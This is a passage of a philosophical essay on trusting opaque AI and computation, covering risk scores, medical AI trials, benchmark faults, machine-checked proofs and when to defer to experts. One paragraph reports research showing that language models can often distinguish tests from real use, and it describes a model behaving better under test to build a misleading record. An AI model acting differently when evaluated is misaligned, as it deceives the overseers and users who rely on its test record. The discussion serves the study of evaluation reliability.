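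A judge who reads the three rules can see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Judges who do not know what a score covers could fail to allow for the seriousness of the charge, or count it twice. In Meehl's terms, someone can correct a prediction for a broken leg only if she knows that the formula does not already include it. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each entry independently has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

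COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin says people could probably interpret it if they saw it. COMPAS is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks. Rudin concedes that deep neural networks bring major gains in recognising images, though she thinks designers can make even those systems partly readable. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to handle more data than people can. Rudin, however, argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a network's predictions, a readable model might capture it too.

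This dispute is partly empirical, and Rudin suggests a way to settle it case by case. Anyone who introduces a black box for a serious decision would have to report how well readable models do at the same task. A stronger version of her proposal would ban the black box if a readable model did equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed on tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional mistake does little harm.

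### The model that scored asthma as a low risk

*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a project from the mid-1990s that critics of black boxes often cite. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger and should go into hospital, and which could take antibiotics at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

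The pattern was real. People with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and doctors treated them as very high-risk, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. The researchers assumed the network had learned the same pattern, considered the network too risky to use, and chose a simpler, slightly less accurate statistical model.

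A longer track record would not have exposed the fault. The researchers would have extended the record by testing the network on more past patients from similar hospitals. Those with asthma would also have been treated intensively and mostly survived, so their low scores would have counted as correct.

London replies that the model was right about what it had learned to predict, which was who dies under normal care. The mistake would be using it to decide who needs care, a different question on which nobody had tested it. This is a good reply, but it relies on somebody noticing that the questions differ. Here the researchers noticed because they could read a rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that they missed two similar problems. A newer kind of readable model later showed that the data also made chest pain and heart disease look protective,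 which no one had realised in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. A trial that sent patients home on the network's advice could have revealed all three problems, but only by endangering those patients.

The newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, and researchers can edit them to remove a harmful pattern. Rudin's argument therefore seems more convincing for data of this kind. London's case is stronger for X-rays and other images, where nobody has recorded the relevant facts in a table and a network may detect more than any readable model.

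### What a clean record proves

Suppose a program has answered *n* questions without a single mistake. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because it could have been lucky. If it errs with probability *p* on each question, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before such luck becomes less than 5 per cent likely:

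(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. After 300 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 per cent. Lowering it to one in a thousand would require about 3,000 such cases. For a program that got 95 out of 100 questions right, the corresponding range for the true error rate is from under 2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

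An error rate of 1 per cent can still be harmful if the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a certain kidney disease, and the program gives wrong advice to all of them and to nobody else. There is a 5 per cent chance that a sample of 300 patients includes none of them, in which case the record shows no errors. The bound is also too optimistic if the cases are not independent. For example, a user learns little more from 300 rewordings of ten questions than from the original ten.

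A record can mislead even if it is long and the program stays the same. For example, a specialist clinic might test 10,000 people, 30 per cent of whom have a disease, with a test that detects 95 per cent of people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). The test correctly flags 2,850 of the 3,000 ill people and wrongly flags 350 of the 7,000 healthy ones, so a positive result is right about 89 per cent of the time.

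Now a screening programme gives the same test to 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are ill. The test flags 95 of the 100 ill people but also 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 16 per cent of positive results are right. The test gives 95 per cent of people the correct result in both places, so nobody could detect the difference from that figure alone. (A test that came back negative for everyone would be correct for 99 per cent of people in the screening programme.) Someone who learned to trust positive results at the clinic would be badly wrong to trust them as much in the programme.

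In practice, sensitivity and specificity can change too. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. The network's accuracy could fall in a hospital that used portable machines differently. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, only a fraction of its answers matched or came close to those of local doctors. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the system's American record did not establish how well it would perform elsewhere. A software update raises the same doubt, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. A track record is evidence about one version of a system, used on one population in one way, and anyone who relies on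 it under other conditions needs a reason to think the differences don't matter.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, run within Sweden's breast screening programme, tested an opaque AI system by measuring patient outcomes. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

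The main outcome was the number of women who had an interval cancer, one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a program could raise that number by flagging slow growths that would never have caused harm, which would not reduce the number of women who fall ill after an all-clear.

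HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. A gap of eleven could easily arise by chance, so the headline "cuts interval cancers by 12%" claims too much. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading, within a margin set in advance, and AI-supported screening met that standard. The same caution applies to the finding, stressed in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026), that the AI group had 16 per cent fewer invasive interval cancers.

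The other benefits were larger. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* adds that false positives did not increase, although its headline reverses the result on interval cancers.

Nobody needed to understand the network to learn this. Women were randomly assigned to one kind of screening or the other, so the two groups should have been alike in age, risk and everything else that might have skewed the comparison. A Swedish woman invited for the same screening has an excellent reason to accept it if she trusts the people who ran the trial.

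The evidence covers version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. It does not show whether the program could work alone, or how well those radiologists would read mammograms without AI after some years of using it. A later study of colonoscopy has increased concern about the second question.

### Why general-purpose AI makes records harder to read

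A mammography program answers one question, and it later becomes clear whether the answer was right. People ask a chatbot about anything, in their own words, and its reply may contain twenty claims. This violates Recht's first condition, that there are only a few possible outcomes. Someone also has to decide what counts as an error before measuring how often the chatbot makes one. For example, every sentence in an answer about a drug may be true, but the answer may still omit the interaction that matters to this patient.

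It is also unclear which cases the record should cover. A chatbot's good results on medical examination questions are some evidence of how it will handle a textbook case laid out in full, but a patient asking about herself may leave out a symptom that an examiner would have mentioned.

Frequent updates make this worse. The MASAI researchers followed women for two years after screening them with one version of one program. AI companies often replace the models behind their chatbots within months, sometimes under the same product name. By the time a two-year chatbot trial published its results, patients might no longer be able to use the model it had tested. They would have to assume that its successor was at least as good on their kind of question, and companies rarely publish enough for anyone to check.

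Instead of long trials, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. These can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to prepare the set, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems (16 per cent of the whole set), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so no simple correction will recover the true score.

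Another problem is that some language models can often distinguish tests from real use, which Meehl's formulas could not do. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On the measure that Wu and Zhang used for faces, where guessing scores 0.5, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but one that behaved better could build up an excellent record that was a poor guide to its ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, though engineers had written their software to recognise the tests and reduce emissions during them.

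A hospital could avoid some of these difficulties by testing one fixed version of a model on its own patients' questions, which would give it a record that a patient at home does not have. It could take 300 of those questions at random and have specialists mark the model's answers without knowing their source. If the specialists found no errors, the 3/*n* bound would apply to that hospital's questions, but staff would have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

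## Proofs, simulations and scientific models that nobody can survey, 1976 to 2026

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics ought to be the one subject where nobody has to rely on a track record, because a proof sets out all the grounds for its conclusion and anyone with enough training can follow the steps for herself. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that nobody could follow in this way.

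Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that regions with a common border always differ. (Two regions that touch only at a point may have the same colour.) They began by supposing that the theorem is false, so that some maps need a fifth colour. They then set out to show that the smallest such map, the one with the fewest regions, cannot exist.

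One easy part of the argument shows that the smallest map needing more than four colours cannot have a region with exactly three neighbours. If it did, that region could be shrunk to a point, the rest of the map coloured with four colours, and the region put back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if an argument of this sort rules it out. Every map has a region with five neighbours or fewer, so the theorem would follow if all such regions were reducible. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that they are, and eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that it failed for regions with five neighbours.

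Appel and Haken used a much longer list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They argued, largely by hand, that the smallest map would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. A computer then checked that every arrangement was reducible. For each one, it went through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of regions, which numbered up to about 200,000. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could have repeated it by hand.

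In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians now believed the four-color theorem partly because of an experiment. He thought that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Mathematicians relied instead on two claims, first that if a certain machine with a certain program returned "yes" for every arrangement, then all of them were reducible, and second that the machine had done so. The second claim is about what happened in a laboratory, and how far to believe it is partly a question for engineers. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who called the theorem proved had changed the meaning of "proof".

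He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius who proves many theorems and then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. In the terms of the earlier sections, they defer to him on his track record.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out that they have a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, a computer gives them another way to find out, so the meaning of "proof" has not changed. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that long calculations by hand also depend on the reliability of whoever does them, so if that dependence makes a belief empirical, much of mathematics was already empirical before computers.

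These replies seem right about the concept of proof. A mathematician who accepted a colleague's calculation was already relying on evidence that someone else held, as Hardwig described. But a reader like Heawood could check a colleague's calculation, which wasn't possible with the computer's. The part done by hand was hardly easier to check. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one that had 633 arrangements and still needed a computer.

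### How a machine checks a proof

Formal verification is a way to check proofs that are too long for people to check themselves. Someone writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference. Lean is currently the best-known system for this.

Suppose a mathematician wants to use Lean to verify that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines a whole number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. She then states that for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if both are even, so is *a* + *b*. To prove this, she takes the *k* with *a* = *k* + *k* and the *m* with *b* = *m* + *m*, and gives *k* + *m* as the number that makes *a* + *b* even. She needs (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) to equal (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which follows from rules about addition in Lean's library. In practice she types short commands, and larger programs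 expand them into a complete record of the steps. A small program called the kernel then accepts the record only if each step obeys one of a fixed set of logical rules. She can leave a gap in the proof by writing "sorry", but anyone can search the file for that word.

The kernel checks a proof in the same way no matter who or what wrote it. A neural network could have found the proof by a process that nobody understands, and the network's past mistakes would be irrelevant once the proof had passed.

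Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. The proof ran to about 60,000 lines in a proof assistant called Coq. Gonthier wrote a program in Coq to check the colourings, proved that it returns "yes" only for reducible arrangements, and had Coq run it, so he did not have to write out the colourings one by one. He also formalised the part of the argument that people had previously checked by hand.

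Tymoczko could still say that belief in the theorem depends on a machine having worked properly. But that belief now depends on Coq's kernel, which specialists can read and people have used for a great many other proofs, rather than on a program written for this one problem.

### What a person must still judge

A kernel can check only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Gonthier's theorem is one line long, but it uses terms such as "map" and "adjacent" that he had to define. If his definition had made regions adjacent when they touched at a single point, five slices of a cake would all be adjacent to each other and need five colours, making the theorem false. If it had been so strict that hardly any regions were adjacent, the theorem would have been trivially true, and the kernel would still have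 accepted its proof.

Mistakes of this kind are common even among careful people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote formal versions of 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed them. They then had AI models look for errors, and found their own mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the published theorem was false as stated, mostly because it left out a trivial assumption. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 such corrections by October 2026. The team could use opaque models for this audit because they checked each reported error themselves. A report of no errors, however, would have been only as reliable as the models' record at finding them.

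The other judgement is whether the kernel is sound. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on Coq, reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. A cautious user can check a proof with a second kernel written by other people. This second check may matter more for proofs by AI, since a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a bug that no human author would have used.

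### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 problems put to the model and form 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22 per cent. The two figures may be compatible, because 42 per cent of 372 families is about 156, which is close to 162. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, found that 19 had a main result labelled as formalised, but it warns that such labels show which files exist, not whether they run.

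If a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can check it without trusting the model or OpenAI. She can read the formal statement, confirm that it matches the claim in the manuscript, and run the kernel on her own computer. Without a Lean proof, she has to follow the manuscript's argument herself or find an expert who has. Until somebody does, her only reasons to believe the result are the model's record and whatever checking OpenAI has done.

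That record is hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. The list would help, particularly if it showed how often the model gave a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong. Readers also cannot assume that the results without Lean proofs are as likely to be correct as those with them, since some may lack one because their argument was faulty and could not be formalised.

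Errors appeared within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen. These seventeen make up a little over 2 per cent of the release, which is a minimum because experts had read few of the manuscripts closely. By late November Sutherland expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worried mainly about results without Lean proofs.

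*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI reviewing tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, which may not all belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. If that pattern is general, the model is better at reaching true conclusions than at proving them correctly, and a reader might do better to accept its theorem than to learn from its proof. Eleven cases are too few to show this. By the method of the last section, even if the conclusions survived in all eleven, the failure rate could be as high as about 24 per cent. Infobae also mentions other manuscripts in the October release whose faults had invalidated their conclusions.

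The same work describes a proof by a mathematician named Nie. The proof had passed twelve rounds of checking by leading AI models before OSVerify found an error in it. Like the guru's disciples in Goldman's example, twelve reviewers add little if they all tend to miss the same things.

Even a Lean proof may not support the manuscript it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a bad proof of the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into Lean, it corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that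 the bad proof was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In one place the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. Bastounis and his co-authors do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician can have good reason to believe the theorem, but if she uses the four-derivative bound in her own work, she is relying on a result that no machine has checked.

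Readers who want to understand why a theorem is true may get little from either kind of proof. In November, *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a *Financial Times* article, quoted the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim could read the proof, and the result had simplified his own work, but nobody had yet verified it and he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them, so other mathematicians had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

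### Opacity in simulations

Physicists and meteorologists relied on computations that nobody could follow long before AI systems wrote proofs. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions in each box change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. A meteorologist knows the equations and could do any one step herself. But when the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand during the First World War, he needed about six weeks to calculate a six-hour change at two places, and the answer was badly wrong.

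Paul Humphreys had such cases in mind when he gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009. As *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes him, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process may be opaque only in practice, in which case she could overcome the opacity with more study or time. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. He thought many simulations had become essentially opaque to humans because they perform too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow.

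Much depends on which steps count as "relevant". Nobody has followed all the colourings in the four-colour proof, and perhaps nobody could, but mathematicians no longer need to, because Gonthier proved that the checking program is correct on every run. Programmers can sometimes prove that parts of a simulation are correct too, but they cannot prove that a network classifies photographs of galaxies correctly, because nobody can define "spiral galaxy" in terms of pixels.

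Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, applies Humphreys's idea to AI proofs. He discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI arrives at an answer as if by helicopter, so people learn nothing from the journey. Schliesser argues that skilled people will have to check such answers, and that machines built to check them would be opaque too. AI reviewers like OSVerify are opaque, but a proof checker's kernel is much less so because it is small enough for specialists to read.

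### Must somebody answer for the tool?

Scientists use many AI systems whose results no proof-checking kernel can check. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that this conflicts with the usual account of why scientists are justified in depending on one another.

According to that account, which goes back to Hardwig, research teams need trust as well as reliance. A climber relies on her rope, but it does not betray her trust if it breaks, because only people can answer for what they do. Scientists must trust their colleagues to have followed accepted procedures and reported honestly. They may also use instruments they do not understand, provided that someone they trust understands the instruments and takes responsibility for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

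Koskinen then points out that many AI systems are essentially opaque even to their developers, so in her view no one can take full, informed responsibility for them, and the chain of trust ends at the machine. Her example is a printed patch of swirling colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed, which made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. A biologist would notice if her classifier called a seagull a toaster, but she might well miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists can use such systems and still depend on one another in the way they should, though she does not tell scientists to stop using them. She finds computational reliabilism unsatisfactory because it deals with reliance and leaves out responsibility.

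She makes an exception for cases where AI only suggests an idea and people justify it separately. AI-written mathematics with a faithful Lean proof fits this exception well, since the proof is public and anyone can check it without knowing how the model found it. The problem arises when the system's output is itself the evidence, as when a network classifies a million images for a survey.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) rejects Koskinen's condition that taking full responsibility for a tool requires fully understanding how it works. He thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control the tool so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He argues that parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they cannot follow what happens in the child's brain. Researchers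 cannot follow everything in their own minds either, so under Koskinen's condition they could not take responsibility even for themselves. Peters adds that the condition might give AI companies an excuse for their products' failures. He also argues that much AI-based science could use readable models, as Rudin recommends.

The example of the child is weak, because a parent who pays for a broken window is not vouching for what the child says about how it broke. The comparison with researchers is harder to answer. Koskinen replies that a scientist's claim does not depend on what went on in her head, because she has to offer a public justification that others can examine. Peters objects that such justifications are often rationalisations, and that programs can produce similar ones for an AI system. A scientist's data can support her conclusion even if she first believed it for another reason,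 but if a network's output is the only evidence, a made-up explanation of it adds no support. Peters is still right that people can be answerable for things they only partly understand, and the premise he attacks looks too strong.

Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) denies a different premise, that scientists may rely on an opaque tool only if they can trust somebody who understands it. He argues that they need good empirical evidence that the tool is reliable in the context where they use it, and trustworthy people who have tested it properly. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts protein shapes.

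A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting protein shapes in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers release the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found, or will soon find, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that in the 2020 round, predictions by the neural network AlphaFold2 often rivalled the experimental structures in accuracy. The network could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them.

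Ortmann's example shows that biologists can have excellent grounds for relying on a network that no one understands. He does not claim that this removes trust between people from science. A biologist who uses AlphaFold2 still has to trust the organisers to have kept the structures secret and the assessors to have scored the predictions fairly. These people can answer for the test even if they cannot answer for the network's inner workings. Koskinen could accept this and still say that nobody is responsible for the choices built into the network during training. This seems less worrying for protein shapes, which experiments can check, than for a system that decides which patients count as ill.

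*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) considers whether predictions of this kind are scientific knowledge. It argues that three claims cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as such knowledge only if they can be derived from established scientific principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It accepts the first two and rejects the third. A strict follower of Locke would rather reject the first and call the predictions well-founded opinions.

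DeepMind and its partners have published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have determined only a small fraction by experiment. The contest gives biologists good reason to rely on predictions for proteins like the ones it tested, but it did not test whether AlphaFold2 can predict if a patient's mutation will stop a protein from working.

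## Why think for oneself when others know better, 2006 to 2026

### Matheson's puzzle

If a person can rely on others and still govern her own beliefs, it is not obvious why she should ever think for herself. For almost any question she might ask, someone else is better placed to answer it. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson presents the problem that someone who loves the truth should take the most reliable route to it, which usually means asking an expert. Yet a person who handed over nearly all her questions would seem to have a poor intellectual life, even if she did it out of love for the truth.

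Matheson sets aside the easy cases, in which people have to think for themselves because they have no time to ask, there are no experts, or they cannot tell who the experts are. His puzzle is about a novice who knows who the experts are and what they think. (If the experts disagree widely, he takes deferring to them to mean suspending judgement.) He asks whether thinking the question through would bring her any epistemic benefit, such as truth, knowledge or understanding, and not just enjoyment.

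In one of his examples, Stan hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky would still hold the National Hockey League's points record without any of his 894 goals, because he had so many assists. Stan could check this against the records of every game, but he would waste his time and might well miscount. In another, a chemist named Cora tells her friend Luna that the formula of caffeine is C₈H₁₀N₄O₂. Luna could try to work it out from measurements, but she would probably get the measurements wrong.

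Some philosophers accept that people should simply ask when others know better. Michael Huemer argued in 2005 that critical thinking is irresponsible where it is less reliable than consulting experts. Dellsén objects in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that this does not explain why people evolved to think things through or why they admire others who do. This objection is weak, because the habit could have evolved when there were few experts to ask, and the admiration could be a mistake. A better reply to Huemer would name something that people lose by only asking experts.

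### Understanding

Matheson's main answer is that people who defer to those who know better lose understanding. His example is Dana, a logic student learning one of De Morgan's laws. Under this law, "it is not both cold and wet" means the same as "it is either not cold or not wet". Dana knows from her professor and textbook that the law is valid. After more thought, she sees why. She now understands something she had taken on trust, though she has gained no new true belief about whether the law is valid. Duncan Pritchard, whom Matheson cites, regards seeing a thing for oneself as the ultimate goal of inquiry.

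Testimony does not pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. Dana's professor can tell her every sentence of the explanation, and she can believe them all without seeing how they fit together. Zagzebski says that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Kenneth Boyd points out that there are exceptions. Someone who knows that his friend has an early class, and that she has heard about roadworks on the way, understands at once why she left home early.

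Dellsén agrees that people have to use their own minds to understand something, but he denies that they have to decide for themselves what to believe about it. He considers someone trying to understand how COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. The person may know the basic reproduction number, which is roughly how many people each patient infects when nobody is immune. The person may also have heard of the standard model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, but does not grasp how the number depends on the model's assumptions. A teacher could get this across by showing the derivation, even if the learner never questioned it.

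Dellsén is right that understanding a claim doesn't require judging independently whether it is true. But Matheson thinks that novices can defer to the experts and also think the question through, in either order, and that a novice whose conclusion conflicts with expert opinion isn't justified in believing it. He objects only to mere deference, which is accepting the experts' answer without thinking any further. Together, the two philosophers give Dana a fairly good reason to keep thinking after her professor has told her the answer, but not yet a reason to assess whether he is right.

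Matheson's next point is that knowing a source's reasons helps a person respond to new evidence. Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. If he then hears that a certain group of studies was badly flawed, he cannot tell whether to change his mind unless he knows whether his source relied on them. If he reads a new study in favour of butter, he may count the same evidence twice, because he cannot tell whether his source had already considered it. Someone who knew the source's reasons could handle both cases, provided the new evidence was not too complicated for her. Bill could also ask his source again, so the advantage is greatest for people who cannot do that.

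Even people who fail to work out an answer can gain something, according to Matheson. Carl reads the main works on climate change but is too weak in statistics to see how the data support the scientists' conclusion. Pam spends a summer on the question of what makes someone the same person over time, on which philosophers are so divided that she cannot justifiably hold any answer. Both end up understanding the debate, and both may become humbler about their abilities. (Matheson grants that people who keep succeeding may become arrogant instead.)

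Dellsén objects to defending independent thought as practice, because the skill gained by judging one question for oneself is useful only if there is some reason to judge other questions for oneself, which the puzzle put in doubt. But the cases Matheson set aside at the start provide such a reason. Everyone eventually faces a question on which they can find no expert, or must decide before they can reach one, and a person who had always deferred would face it without practice. How much practice people lose by taking ready-made answers is a question for experiments.

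### What independent thinkers do for other people

Dellsén's own answer is that people should think for themselves for the sake of others. About 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. They have mostly assessed the theory for themselves, often using different kinds of evidence, and they would be very unlikely to agree on it if it were false. If a small, powerful group had proposed the theory and all the others had believed it on the group's word, those others, like the disciples of Goldman's guru, would give the public no further reason to believe it.

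An expert who thinks independently may even make herself less reliable while making the group more so. Suppose an eminent specialist gives the right answer to 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and eleven ordinary doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time when they think for themselves. If all eleven defer to the specialist, each of them is right 80 per cent of the time, and so is the majority. If they think for themselves and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least six of them are right is

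Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to 11, which is about 0.92

Each doctor has become less reliable, but following the majority now works better than following the specialist. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved the general result that if people are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

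Most of this gain disappears if the doctors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all eleven take their answer from one textbook on half of the questions, and the textbook is right 70 per cent of the time. Each doctor is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 81 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the specialist. If they used the textbook for every question, the majority would be right 70 per cent of the time, and they would do better to defer to the specialist. Eleven doctors who consulted the same AI system would have the same problem, even if each of them felt they had reached their own conclusion.

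Dellsén applies his argument only to experts, so it does not solve the puzzle for novices like Luna. He accepts this and says that laypeople should defer to climate scientists about the climate. Still, most people are experts on something, if only their own work, and his argument gives them a good reason not to copy their colleagues' opinions about it.

Dellsén rejects a more optimistic defence inspired by John Stuart Mill, according to which independent thinkers disagree more and their disagreements lead everybody to look for better evidence. A community with only two independent thinkers can still be evenly split, if each has half of the others as followers. And if the followers began to think for themselves, many might come round to the same view. Disagreements also don't always help. In the late nineteenth century, German researchers on vision divided into the schools of Hermann von Helmholtz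 and Ewald Hering, who disagreed about whether people learn to see space or are born able to, and about whether the eye has three kinds of colour receptor or four. The dispute absorbed much of the field's effort into the 1920s, and neither school took compromise theories seriously. Dellsén needs only one such case, because he uses it only to show that disagreement is not reliably useful.

### A virtue between servility and refusing to listen

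Thinking for oneself may be valuable as part of a good intellectual character. Matheson places a virtue between the Maverick's independence and the Codependent's servility. A person with this virtue judges well when to rely on herself, acts on that judgement in her inquiries, and does so because she cares about the truth. Someone who defers out of cowardice lacks the virtue, even if deferring was the right choice.

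This describes a good thinker but leaves open the puzzle of when it is good judgement to rely on oneself. Matheson has to supply the reasons. He says people should lean towards deferring if others know more, or if refusing to believe someone would wrong that person. For example, a man insults his partner if he will not believe the dogs have been fed until he sees evidence. People should lean towards thinking for themselves if they are experts or want to understand. These are largely the reasons already discussed, and the virtue is the skill of weighing them.

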